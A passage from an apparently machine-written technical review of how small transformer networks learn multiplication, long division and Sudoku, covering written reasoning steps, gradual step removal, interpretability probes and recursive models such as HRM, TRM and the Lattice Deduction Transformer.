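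A step-by-step procedure can fail if a single step is too large. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained networks on the four basic operations. The networks had about 10.6 million parameters, not counting the table that represents their large vocabulary. For multiplication, the network split both factors by place value, wrote down every partial product, and then added them all on one line. For 983 × 43, it wrote six correct partial products (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9) but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269.

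The best network got 11.2% of 1,000 products right, although it added two numbers of up to three digits correctly 93% of the time. Kasliwal proposes adding the partial products one at a time but did not test this. The running sum in Yu and colleagues' format works much like that, and their 16-million-parameter network did far better. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including how they divide numbers into tokens, so the comparison supports the proposal only indirectly.

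Division improved when Kasliwal changed the steps. The earlier format had the network guess large parts of the quotient, while the new one follows long division as taught in school. For 3024 ÷ 6, the network divides 30 by 6 to get 5, brings down the 2 and divides it by 6 to get 0 with 2 left over, then brings down the 4 and divides 24 by 6 to get 4. The answer is 504, and each line produces at most one digit of it.

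Kasliwal combined these steps with training in four stages: addition and subtraction, the multiplication table, longer multiplications, and finally long division. Later stages kept some practice from earlier ones. Division accuracy rose from 4% to 56% in an ordinary transformer, and from 20% to 60% in a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parts for each token. The headline result, a rise from 4% to 60%, combines the first network's starting accuracy with the second's final accuracy. Each figure is based on 25 problems and has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this large.

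The staging's contribution is less clear. An ordinary network trained in stages with the old division steps scored only 4%, so staging wasn't enough by itself, but no run used the new steps without staging.

In a larger test, the ordinary network solved 86.7% of 300 divisions by a single digit and 9.4% of 700 divisions by a two-digit number. The gap may exist because the format doesn't write out the trial multiplication needed to find, for instance, how often 37 goes into 215. After 20,000 further training steps, accuracy on single-digit divisors fell to zero because the training file had started again from the addition stage.

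Kasliwal also concludes that networks need to train on ordinary English first, since those with almost no such training scored 2% or less. But Yu and colleagues' networks learned to multiply without any English training. Kasliwal's written steps include phrases such as "bring down" and "with 3 zeros", so his networks may need English more for the format of the steps than for the arithmetic.

Valle and Reid's bracket puzzles show more directly what written steps do in a very small network. In one task, the network has to find the path to the most deeply nested bracket, either by answering at once or by deleting brackets step by step until only the answer remains. Valle and Reid tested it on depths they had left out of training. Written steps raised accuracy from 80.5% to 98.0% when those depths were in the middle of the range, and from 50.9% to 66.7% when they were the greatest depths.

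When the smallest depths were missing from training, written steps lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 21.6%. Shallow sequences have more brackets to remove, so these problems needed many more steps than any in training. The network could see all its earlier steps, and its failure resembles the one Abbe and colleagues found with a full history.

Valle and Reid also tested whether the steps helped only by giving the network more tokens to compute with. When they replaced the content of the steps with dots in training, accuracy on randomly chosen missing depths fell from 95.4% to 9.8%, far below the 93.6% for direct answers. Leaving out 15% of the steps at random raised accuracy on the same test from 85.2% to 95.4%, probably because the network has to learn to continue from many different intermediate states instead of memorizing one fixed sequence.

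### Looking ahead without writing steps

A network that writes one token at a time has to choose each token before writing the next. For example, the first blank cell in a 4 × 4 Sudoku, which uses the digits 1 to 4, might allow either 1 or 3. If a later blank in the same row can only hold 3, the first must hold 1, but a network that fills the cells in order has to work this out before it writes anything.

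Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, trained a two-layer transformer to do this internally, with a method they call latent lookahead. Before writing its first digit, the network takes its final internal state, which it would normally use to compute the next token's probabilities, and feeds it back in as an extra input. It repeats this once for each token of the solution. The first extra state is trained to predict the first token of the solution, the second to predict the second, and so on. The extra states can all draw on one another, so what the network computes for a later cell can change its choice for an earlier one.

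Lookahead training raised accuracy from 78.0% to 93.5% on 4 × 4 Sudokus and from 12.5% to 35.5% on 9 × 9 puzzles with 32 to 50 blanks. Giving the network the same number of placeholder tokens without this training raised accuracy to 86.0% on the small puzzles but did not improve it on the large ones. An ordinary network with 32 layers solved only 80.0% of the small puzzles.

The score on 9 × 9 puzzles is well below what Yu and colleagues got with written steps on easy Sudokus, but Yu and colleagues trained on 36,000 worked puzzles, ten times as many. Noci and colleagues did not test written steps on Sudoku. A program also can't check internal states the way it checks a written board. On the small puzzles, Noci and colleagues could follow part of the process by converting the states into probabilities for the four digits. The first cell's probabilities moved towards the right digit as the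 lookahead went on. When they added the method to a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters, the model solved no more Sudokus than before.

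## How transformers learn, or fail to learn, to multiply without written steps

A transformer that writes no intermediate steps has to compute each digit of a product internally. By the digit formula given earlier, each one is the last digit of a column total, which is the sum of the products aᵢbⱼ for that place and the carry from the right. For 27 × 34 = 918, the units column total is 7 × 4 = 28, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 2. The tens column total is 7 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 2 = 31, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 3. The hundreds column total is 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, so the digit is 9. Each column total determines both its own digit and the next carry.

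### Why the middle digits are hardest

In a product of two four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on one pair of input digits, while the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen pairs. The leading digit formally depends on all sixteen, but the first digits of the two factors mostly determine it. For example, 4826 × 7318 is 35,316,668. Raising the last digit of the first factor by one gives 35,323,986, which has the same first three digits. Raising its first digit by one instead gives 42,634,668, which has the same last three digits as the original product, so only the two middle digits change in both cases.

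The same pattern shows up in trained networks. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers and scored each digit of the answer separately. The units digit was always right, and the leading digit was right 91.3% of the time. The six middle digits were right 9.5% to 13.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

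Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, describe the difficulty as high "sensitivity", the average number of single-digit changes to a binary input that flip an output digit. The sensitivity of a product's middle digits grows in proportion to the length of the factors. Earlier theory they draw on suggests that gradient training has trouble finding networks that compute highly sensitive functions. Their two-layer transformers failed to learn to multiply binary numbers with up to 16 digits, mainly because of the middle digits, but succeeded at every length when they wrote out steps.

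### Training that removes the steps gradually

Written steps let a network store intermediate results, and during training they also show it a procedure. Implicit chain of thought keeps only the second benefit, because the network sees written steps in training but answers directly afterwards. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) did this by training one network to reproduce the internal states of another that had learned to write its steps.

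*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduces a simpler method. The researchers first train a network to write all its steps, then delete tokens from the beginning of the steps a few at a time, continuing to train after each deletion. They write numbers with the last digit first, so 12 × 34 becomes 21 × 43, the steps 48 and 360 become 84 + 063, and the answer is 804. If they deleted one token at a time, the first deletion would leave 4 + 063, the second would leave + 063, and the sixth would leave only the question and answer.

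Each deletion disrupts training, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer (the program that adjusts the parameters) every time and occasionally deleted extra tokens in advance. Deleting tokens from the end of the steps, or deleting them twice as fast, worked less well. They used GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters. When multiplying two nine-digit numbers, it reached 99% accuracy with this method and 0% with direct training, which uses only questions and answers. With two eleven-digit numbers, it could not learn to multiply without any written steps, but it still got more than 70% right when some of the steps were left in.

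To study what such a network does internally, Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which gradual removal works and direct training fails. They settled on the two-layer transformer mentioned earlier, with four attention heads (the units within a layer that each choose which positions to read from), multiplying two four-digit numbers. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 problems, removing eight tokens of the written steps after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test problems right.

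Direct training left the same network at about 1% accuracy, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. About 81% of the individual digits were correct, so an answer had one or two wrong digits on average. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not improve the results.

Removing the steps makes transformers less accurate on harder problems. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) applied this approach to simulating simple machines that move between a few states as they read a sequence. Even one-layer transformers learned to do this without written steps, but they solved out-of-distribution problems much less often than networks that kept writing their steps.

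### What the successful network computes

Bai and colleagues found that the successful network uses its two layers to store and retrieve products. In the first layer, each head attends to two digits at a time, one from each factor, and stores information about that pair at the current position. In the second layer, the heads retrieve the relevant information from these positions.

For example, the hundreds digit depends on the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the lower columns. When the network reads b₀, first-layer heads attend to a₂ and b₀. When it reads b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. The products for the carry are stored at other positions, including that of the first answer digit. Just before the network writes the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to exactly these positions. A position can therefore hold information about digits other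 than the one written there.

To check whether the network combines these products correctly, Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a number from a network's internal state. The probe recovered the column totals much more accurately from the successful network than from the directly trained one. When they changed one input digit at a time, they also found that early input digits had too little influence on the middle of the directly trained network's answer.

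The successful network represents digits with six periodic functions. For a digit n, these are a constant, a sine and cosine that repeat every ten digits, a sine and cosine that repeat every five, and a term that separates even from odd digits. In three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another parallel to it. This suits multiplication because only the last digit of a column total appears in the answer, so totals of 31 and 1 should lead to the same output. The six functions account for 99% of the variation in the network's final state, but only 84% in the vectors that represent the input digits. The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because six functions fitted to ten random numbers would account for more than half of their variation.

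A probe can show that a network's state contains some information, but not that the network uses it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* tested whether a six-layer transformer that answers without written steps uses the carry information in its state. In that network, the carry into a column corresponds to an angle on a ring-shaped pattern of internal states. The experiment paired problems that had different carries but (nearly always) the same column sum, and copied one internal vector from the first problem's calculation into the second's. For the thousands digit, copying the vector after the fifth layer made the network write the digit that matched the first problem's carry in 84% of cases.

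This is good evidence that the network uses the carry, or at least the column total, since the test can't distinguish the two. Copying one vector worked less well for some other columns, where the carry first appears at a neighbouring position. The remaining errors were nearly always off by one, as expected if the network slightly misjudged the carry.

### Why direct training stalls

During direct training, Bai and colleagues' network quickly learned the first digit and last two digits of the answer, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds. Their error did not fall even when they were the only remaining source of error and all further training acted on them.

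A likely reason is that a partly correct calculation barely reduces the training loss. If a network adds up nine of the ten products behind a digit and misses the tenth, the last digit of its total is often wrong. Training proceeds by small improvements, and few are available until the network has nearly all the parts of the calculation. The digits at either end of the answer can be guessed well from a few input digits.

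Other studies of the order in which transformers learn support this. *Shattered Compositionality* trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The networks learned the units digit early and the other digits from left to right, whereas people doing long multiplication start with the units and move left. The study attributes such orders to statistical links in the training data. When four numbers are added, for instance, the leading input digits alone help predict the leading output digit, but lower input digits help predict lower output digits only if the carry into the next column is known. When the training data contained random digits in the thousands place, the network failed to learn any of the lower digits.

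Bai and colleagues then tested whether a hint would get direct training past the stall. They added a second training objective, in which the network also had to predict each column total from the output of its second-layer heads:

L = L_answer + λ · L_total

Here L_answer is the usual error in predicting the next token, L_total is the average squared error in the column totals, and λ sets the weight of L_total. For 27 × 34, the target totals would be 28, 31 and 9. Trained with this loss, the two-layer network got 99% of four-digit products right without seeing written steps. However, the column totals are a large hint, because they are the main intermediate result of the algorithm.

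Bai and colleagues conclude that larger networks don't solve the problem. Other experiments make that look too general:

- Qiu and colleagues got 0% on products of two five-digit numbers with one layer, 79.1% with more layers, and 99.9% with more layers and the answer written last digit first.
- *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* found that the spaces between digits were crucial. The accuracies of 78% to 89% mentioned earlier came from networks that saw a space between every two digits. Without the spaces, the one network tested reached 1%.
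- *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) padded numbers with zeros to equal length and reversed the answer. GPT-2 Small then learned to multiply two 15-digit numbers directly with 84% accuracy.

Spaces between digits may help because, without them, the position that holds one digit also has to predict the next. With spaces, the position that holds the space only has to make the prediction. The study did not test this explanation separately, and the extra positions may just give the network more room to compute.

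It is less clear why depth helped Qiu and colleagues but not Bai and colleagues, whose models also wrote answers last digit first. The two experiments used different amounts of data and different training settings, and no experiment varied these one at a time. Direct training therefore fails in some set-ups but not in others.

### Is the long-range dependency a mirage?

Wei disputes the whole diagnosis. Long multiplication, as taught in school, needs only a few neighbouring digits at a time, so he argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer. He calls a difficulty a "mirage" if another layout and architecture remove it while needing a simpler rule and generalising better.

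His layout is a grid of binary digits in which the cell in row i and column j contains aᵢbⱼ. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. Each cell in the first column is divided by 2, keeps the remainder and passes the quotient down as a carry. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column changes as follows, with the units at the left:

1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 2, 1, 0 → 1, 0, 2, 0 → 1, 0, 0, 1

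The last line is 1001 in binary, which is 9.

The 321-parameter network mentioned earlier learns this rule by looking at each cell and its eight neighbours. It was trained on 6-bit numbers and could multiply 4,096-bit numbers in testing by repeating the rule until the grid stopped changing. All ten training runs, each with different random starting values, succeeded.

However, much of the algorithm is built into the set-up. The grid already contains every single-digit product, arranged so that digits of the same place value meet. The network also receives a signal showing whether each value is odd or even, and a rounding step removes small errors. A hand-written program supplies the correct next grid as the training target, so the network does not have to discover the procedure from answers alone.

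The transformer has little left to learn. At each step, a cell in the first column receives at most one bit from the diagonal, so no cell ever exceeds 3. The next value of a first-column cell depends on its current value, the value above it and the arriving bit, which gives at most 32 combinations. The other columns only pass their values along.

An older experiment suggests that a local network can learn to multiply with less help. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained a network of about 30,000 parameters that also applies one local rule repeatedly. It received binary numbers as a plain sequence and trained only on answers, starting with short numbers and going up to 20 bits. The best version made no errors on 2,000-bit numbers. But they trained 729 versions for each result, and usually only a few worked at that length. Wei's experiment was probably reliable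 in large part because it used a grid and step-by-step targets.

As with the long carry chains in addition, good scores on random numbers can hide errors. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) studied networks of the same kind that got more than 99% of random 100-digit decimal products right but failed much more often when a carry had to pass through many digits. One network got 38 of the 100 single-digit products wrong when the digits had many leading zeros. Wei tested 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. His network is less prone to this problem because its rule has so few cases and rounding stops errors from building up, but he reports no test on long carries.

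The transformers that learned Wei's single steps but failed to repeat them had 6,625 parameters, and their accuracy fell to zero beyond the training lengths. Wei explains that attention spreads its weights over all cells, so the weights change when the grid grows. This shows that a transformer can fit a local rule on small grids in a way that fails on larger ones. The failure on larger grids doesn't explain Bai and colleagues' stall, which occurred at a fixed length and without intermediate targets.

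Wei proves that no single step of multiplication needs distant information. But a middle digit of the product depends on most of the input, and in the grid that information travels one cell at a time. The network therefore needs about as many steps as the numbers have bits (for example, 4,106 steps for 4,096 bits). A transformer that writes no intermediate steps has a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are.

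Theory supports this trade-off for simplified transformers in which each attention head reads only the position it ranks highest. Amiri and colleagues proved that to get the product's middle digit right on every input, such a network with a fixed number of layers and heads must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the length of the factors. Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, extended this to random factors and complete products. With too few written tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer. Baliga and Kim also found a mistake in a lemma in the earlier work, but it does not affect the theorem about the middle digit.

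These bounds have little bearing on networks as small as Bai and colleagues'. In the simplest case that Baliga and Kim work out, the guarantee holds only above 8,192 bits, and they state that their results don't predict the accuracy of trained models. The bounds also don't cover ordinary attention's ability to combine information from all positions at once.

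## How small networks represent and solve Sudoku

The clues that determine a Sudoku cell differ from puzzle to puzzle, whereas in multiplication the same pairs of input digits always determine a given digit of the answer. A network therefore also has to find out which Sudoku cell it can fill next. Small networks solve Sudoku in two main ways. Some learn from the written moves of a solver program and fill in one cell at a time. Others repeatedly revise the whole board at once.

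### Learning from a solver's moves

A solving trace lists the clues of a puzzle and then every move a program made to solve it. Shah and colleagues wrote each move as three tokens, for the row, the column and the digit, and their traces contain no guesses. Giannoulis and colleagues used one token per move, so that 359 puts a 9 in row 3, column 5, and they taught the network to guess. When naked and hidden singles run out, the trace contains a marker, followed by the number of guesses now open and then a guess. If some cell later has no possible digit left, another marker records the dead end, and the next move puts a different digit in the cell of the last guess. Earlier moves stay in the trace, so the last digit written for each cell counts as the answer.

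Guessing makes a large difference on unselected puzzles. The network of Giannoulis and colleagues solved 99% of random puzzles. Shah and colleagues trained the same architecture without guesses, and it solved 67.2% of a very similar collection.

Giannoulis and colleagues then simplified the search. The network makes a single guess and applies the simple rules, and if this does not finish the puzzle, it starts over with no record of the attempt. This method solved 99.8% of random puzzles, more than the nested guessing did. They suggest that traces with wrong guesses also teach a network to make wrong guesses, whereas the simpler method trains only on guesses that worked. Its training minimises the expected number of attempts. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the network gives to the guesses that would unlock the puzzle, each attempt succeeds with probability p₁ + p₂ + …, so the expected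 number of attempts is

1 / (p₁ + p₂ + …).

The median number of guesses was 1.5, compared with 2.3 for filling in the correct digit in blank cells chosen at random. The network had therefore learned something about which cells help most in solving a puzzle, as well as which digits are right.

### Rows, columns and boxes inside the network

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the same eight-layer architecture to find out what it computes. Their traces covered 2.7 million puzzles, and the network solved 97.5% of 150,000 held-out grids. The program that produced the traces writes down every naked single before it looks for hidden singles.

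One study trained linear probes on a Sudoku network's state after it had read the clues but before it made any move. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on records of the board game Othello store the state of each cell. In the Sudoku network, probes for the digit in each cell were only about 80% accurate. Probes for questions such as "does row 3 already contain a 7?" made no errors in the middle layers, for all nine digits and all 27 rows, columns and boxes.

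This format suits the rules of the puzzle because the sum of three yes-or-no values then shows whether a digit is a candidate for a blank cell. Probes for each cell's candidates were also perfectly accurate in the middle layers, and their geometry fits this explanation. If each candidate probe is a sum of three independent directions, one each for the row, column and box, then the probes for two cells should have a similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one of the three, and 2/3 if they share two. The measured similarities were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share none.

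Shah and colleagues had already found signs of candidate sets in their network's outputs. They made the network name digits for blank cells that it had not chosen to fill, and compared its top choices with a solver's candidates for those cells. The average overlap was 93% with 35 cells filled and 99% with 75. These figures may somewhat overstate the network's ability, because the test took the number of candidates from the solver and included only puzzles that the network solved.

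To test whether the network uses the row, column and box information, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited that information in the network's state. For a move that puts a 7 in row 3, column 5, for example, they changed the state along only three directions, those for a 7 in row 3, in column 5 and in box 2, giving each the value it has after the move. The network then computes as if the 7 were already there. Across 300 boards, editing the middle layers lowered the network's score for the move from 16.8 to about −8 and changed its first choice in 99% of cases. The changed choice is weak evidence, because the same edit changed it at least 95% of the time even in the earliest layers, before the representation has settled. The drop in score is more informative, because it was largest in the layers where the representation forms.

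Many attention heads in the middle layers concentrate on a particular row, column or box, or on a group of three. They lower the scores of digits already present there and raise those of missing digits. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of one such head with its average, the scores of illegal moves rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in the region the head covers and fell slightly in a comparable region.

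A separate mechanism handles forced cells. Each transformer layer also contains neurons, simple units that process each position separately. In the last layer, 91 of these neurons each respond when one particular cell has exactly one candidate left, and together they cover all 81 cells. Before these neurons act, the right digit already ranks first among the nine for its cell in 98.8% of cases. The neurons raise the scores of all nine digits about equally, so they select which cell to fill after earlier layers have selected the digit. On boards with two forced cells, switching off the neurons for one cell cut the probability of the correct move there by 0.59 and slightly raised the score of the other cell.

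### What the traces leave unexplained

Kniazev and Fijalkow explain how the network makes the most common kind of move, the naked single, but not how it finds a hidden single, chooses a cell for a guess or recognises a dead end. After a failed guess, the network also has to disregard every digit it has written since that guess, although they all remain in its input. The probes for rows, columns and boxes work along the whole trace, but the study does not separately examine what happens to this information when a guess fails.

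The network also gets much of what it appears to work out from the traces. Because the solver program writes out every naked single before anything else, a network that imitates it has to detect naked singles. Kniazev and Fijalkow's study shows how a transformer can carry out a solving procedure, but not whether it would find one by itself. When Shah and colleagues trained on solutions in a fixed order, the network solved 7.2% of puzzles, which suggests that it would not easily find one. Kniazev and Fijalkow also did not test other network sizes or traces without backtracking.

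### The order of filling cells

In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the network solved about 1% of puzzles with random order, even fewer than with fixed order. When trained on the solver's order, it solved 87.2%, and keeping five partial solutions at once raised this to the 94.2% mentioned earlier.

In a further test, a solver program chose each cell to fill, and the network supplied only the digit. The network trained in the solver's order then filled 99.0% of cells correctly, up from 94.2%, so most of its mistakes had come from choosing the wrong cell. The network trained in random order improved by only about three percentage points, to 54.6%. It had apparently not learned the easy deductions, perhaps because so many of the digits it was trained to predict could not yet be deduced. The better network most often overlooked cells whose digits could be deduced from their box, possibly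 because its input gives each digit's row and column but not its box.

A masked diffusion model can determine the order in which it fills cells. It is trained to predict the hidden digits in partly hidden solutions. To solve a puzzle, it starts with every blank cell hidden and reveals one at a time, usually the one whose digit it predicts with the highest probability. Kim and No trained such a network, with 5.3 million parameters, on Sudoku-Extreme and compared this "most confident first" order with a random one. They also compared training with randomly hidden cells to training that hides the cells still blank when the network fills the puzzle in most-confident-first order. The table shows the percentage of blank cells filled correctly.

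| Cells hidden in training | Order of filling | All test puzzles | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 56.5 | 37.0 |
| Random | Most confident first | 62.9 | 35.7 |
| Matched to confidence | Random | 59.9 | 43.2 |
| Matched to confidence | Most confident first | 75.3 | 60.9 |

The order alone helped on ordinary puzzles but not on the hardest ones. The large gains came when training and solving used the same order. Filling the most confident cell first was more accurate overall than the orders that Kim and No derived from a solver. These figures are per-cell accuracies, and a network that gets three quarters of the cells right may still solve few whole puzzles.

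The same kind of training made the network worse at addition. On 32-digit sums with the longest carry chains, it raised the error rate from 0.8% to 9.2%, although the same network made no errors when it had to work from right to left. The network was confident about a digit at the end of a carry chain because the nearby columns seemed to determine it, so it wrote the digit before tracing the carry. In Sudoku, a confident digit is usually one that the row, column and box do determine, and filling it in narrows the choices elsewhere. The benefit of writing confident digits first therefore depends on whether the network's confidence follows the logic of the task.

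### Refining the whole board

A network that fills cells one by one cannot easily take back a digit unless its traces teach it to. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) instead keeps an internal state for all 81 cells and updates it repeatedly. It consists of two four-layer transformers with 27 million parameters in total. If x stands for the puzzle, z_L for a state that changes often and z_H for one that changes less often, the updates are

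z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), twice, and then z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H), once.

One pass goes through this cycle twice, and the network makes up to 16 passes before it reads a digit for each cell from z_H. Sixteen passes amount to 384 layers of computation, far more than an ordinary small transformer has. During training, the network produces a full board after each pass, and its parameters are adjusted based on the error in that board before the next pass begins. To save memory, the adjustment uses only the last update of each transformer. HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles after training on 1,000 puzzles and their variants. A network of the same size that answered in a single pass solved none.

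*Less is More* introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which simplifies HRM by replacing its two transformers with a single two-layer network of 5 million parameters. The network keeps a current answer y and a working state z. Each pass has three rounds, and each round updates z six times and then y once. Training backpropagates through the whole last round, which accounts for most of the improvement over HRM. With HRM's shortcut, TRM solved 56.5% of the puzzles instead of 87.4%. Making the network larger reduced accuracy, to 79.5% with four layers and 82.4% with two separate networks, probably because larger networks overfit on only 1,000 training puzzles.

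The 87.4% score came from a version of TRM without attention, which combines information from the 81 cells with fixed learned weights and so is not a transformer in the usual sense. It solved none of the 30 × 30 mazes in the same study. The version with attention solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes. When Davis and colleagues tested a public reproduction of TRM, it solved 79.5% of the Sudokus, while the original HRM reached 55.4%, close to its published score.

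HRM's division into a fast and a slow state seems to matter little. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, transformers that repeatedly updated a single state did about as well on Sudoku as HRM, and one did slightly better. The repetition is essential, since a plain transformer of similar size that ran only once left more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong on average. For TRM, however, keeping the answer separate from the working state did help, as a version with one state solved only 71.9% of puzzles.

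### Do these networks reason or guess?

On average, HRM's board improves steadily from pass to pass, but Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found a different pattern in single puzzles. The error usually falls quickly at first, stays level for many passes, and then either drops to zero almost at once or never does. In some of the failures, the internal state settles on a wrong board. In one example they examined in detail, the wrong board broke only a few rules, and every direct path from it to the right one led through boards that broke slightly more. A process that only reduces the number of violations would get stuck there.

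HRM could also fail on a puzzle with a single blank cell. On nearly complete boards, it kept a correct answer through later passes only about 75% of the time. The training puzzles were all very hard, so the network had seen few almost finished boards. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Much larger gains came from repeated attempts. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits of each puzzle in nine ways and ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. They then took a majority vote among the runs that reached an answer. With the easier training puzzles as well, this solved 96.9%. They conclude that HRM guesses more than it reasons. The sudden jumps and the wrong boards support that description, but the gain from voting is weak evidence either way, since voting would help any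 solver whose mistakes vary from attempt to attempt. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports similar gains for TRM, including 97% from running several copies and taking the answer of whichever stops first.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* concludes more favourably that HRM gradually refines a solution while taking the rules into account. It relies largely on averages over many puzzles, which also look smooth in Ren and Liu's data. Its probes predicted rule violations and the correctness of each cell from HRM's state with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions they found harmed the network no more than removing random ones. Interventions on Kniazev and Fijalkow's trace-trained network gave a much clearer result. The two studies intervened in different ways on very different networks, so it is unclear whether written traces make the internal representation easier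 to locate.

### The Lattice Deduction Transformer, step by step

Between passes, HRM and TRM carry over internal states that no program can read. Davis and colleagues designed the Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT) to carry over a grid of candidates instead. For each cell, the grid records which of the nine digits are still possible, which takes 729 yes-or-no values in all. "Lattice" is the mathematical term for the way such grids are ordered, from one that rules out nothing to one that rules out everything. A solving attempt repeats these steps:

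1. A four-layer transformer reads the grid and runs 16 times in a row. It gives each remaining candidate a probability of still being possible, and it also gives the probability that the board has become unsolvable.
2. A program crosses out every candidate whose probability is below about 0.1.
3. The attempt ends in a conflict if a cell has no candidates left or if the probability that the board is unsolvable exceeds 0.6. If every cell has exactly one candidate and there is no conflict, the puzzle counts as solved.
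4. Otherwise, the program picks a random cell with at least two candidates and fills in the digit to which the network gives the highest score. The new grid goes back to the first step.

LDT runs 64 attempts at the same puzzle in parallel instead of backtracking. When one ends in a conflict, the program replaces it with a fresh copy of the puzzle. The attempts differ because the program randomly picks cells and switches off some of the network's units, and it rotates, reflects or relabels the board in a new way at each step. If no attempt succeeds within a set number of rounds, LDT gives no answer.

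A wrongly eliminated candidate ruins an attempt, while a wrongly kept one only prolongs it. The training therefore penalises a wrong elimination eight times as heavily. If a candidate's true chance of being right is p, a network that minimises this penalty gives it the value

q = 8p / (8p + 1 − p).

A value of 0.1 corresponds to p ≈ 0.014, so an ideally trained network would cross out a digit only if that digit had less than about a 1.4% chance of being right.

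The target for each training step is the part of the known solution that still fits the grid. If the grid rules out the solution, the target is a conflict. Most of the grids come from the network's own attempts, so it trains on situations like those it will meet when solving puzzles. Davis and colleagues also start some attempts with correct digits filled in, and a quarter of them with some wrong digits, which gives the network more practice at recognising conflicts.

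After 4,000 training steps, which took 13 minutes on one GPU, LDT solved 99.988% of the 422,786 test puzzles within 1,000 rounds. It reached the 99.999% mentioned earlier with up to 10,000 rounds. Three networks with different random starting values together gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million evaluations. In every other failure, LDT ran out of rounds and gave no answer. The leading language models that Davis and colleagues tested in 2026 solved 44% to 68% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles they received, without special training. The table shows Davis and colleagues' results for the small networks, with LDT limited to 1,000 rounds.

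| Network | Parameters | Training, in 10¹⁵ operations | Per puzzle, in 10¹² operations | Solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 1,466 | 0.22 | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| TRM | 5M | 2,136 | 0.41 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| LDT, 1,000 training steps | 0.8M | 4.7 | 9.6 | 99.36% | 0.06% |
| LDT, 4,000 training steps | 0.8M | 18.7 | 1.5 | 99.988% | 0.0003% |

LDT needs far less training than HRM or TRM but more computation per puzzle. Longer training shortens the search. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training steps, the median number of network runs per puzzle fell from 1,142 to 162. Search is still necessary because about 75% of the test puzzles remain unsolved after the first round.

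### Which parts of the search are learned

The network learns which candidates to cross out, when a board has become unsolvable, and which digit to try. Nobody programs in the rule that a row cannot contain two 7s, so the network has to infer it from solved puzzles. Running the transformer 16 times per step is important. With a single run per step, LDT solved only 48% of the puzzles, although it still gave no wrong answers.

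Davis and colleagues designed the rest of the method themselves. They chose the grid of candidates, made eliminations permanent within an attempt, and had the cell for each guess picked at random. Ordinary program code runs the parallel attempts, restarts after a conflict, and applies the rotations, reflections and relabellings, which give the network some knowledge of Sudoku in advance. The trace-trained networks of Giannoulis and colleagues and of Kniazev and Fijalkow write their own guesses and backtracking, but only because they imitate a program that already searches this way.

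No program checks LDT's finished grid against the rules of Sudoku. Each test puzzle has only one solution and LDT cannot change the clues, so every wrong answer must repeat a digit in some row, column or box. A check for repeated digits, which takes a few lines of code, would have caught all four wrong answers.

LDT's tendency to give no answer rather than a wrong one also depends on its training. When Davis and colleagues trained it on the 1,000 puzzles without any rotated, reflected or relabelled variants, it still solved 96.5% of the test puzzles, but nearly all its failures were wrong answers. On the larger snowflake Sudokus described earlier, LDT answered 0.2% of the puzzles wrongly after training on six to eight hexagons, but 15.8% after training on four to six.

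## When an unreliable checker still raises accuracy

The accuracy μⁿ applies to a network that never retries a step. Yu and colleagues worked out how it changes if the network also checks each proposed step and retries any it rejects, even though many of its verdicts are wrong.

### The four rates

The theory treats a problem as a chain of n equally difficult steps, and each accepted step brings the answer one step closer. A state is good if it can still lead to the right answer and hopeless if it cannot. A wrong step leads from a good state to a hopeless one. Besides the step accuracy μ, which applies to good states, three rates describe the network:

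- The wrongful acceptance rate e+ is the share of wrong steps that the checker accepts.
- The wrongful rejection rate e− is the share of correct steps that the checker rejects.
- The rate f is the chance that the checker rejects a step proposed from a hopeless state.

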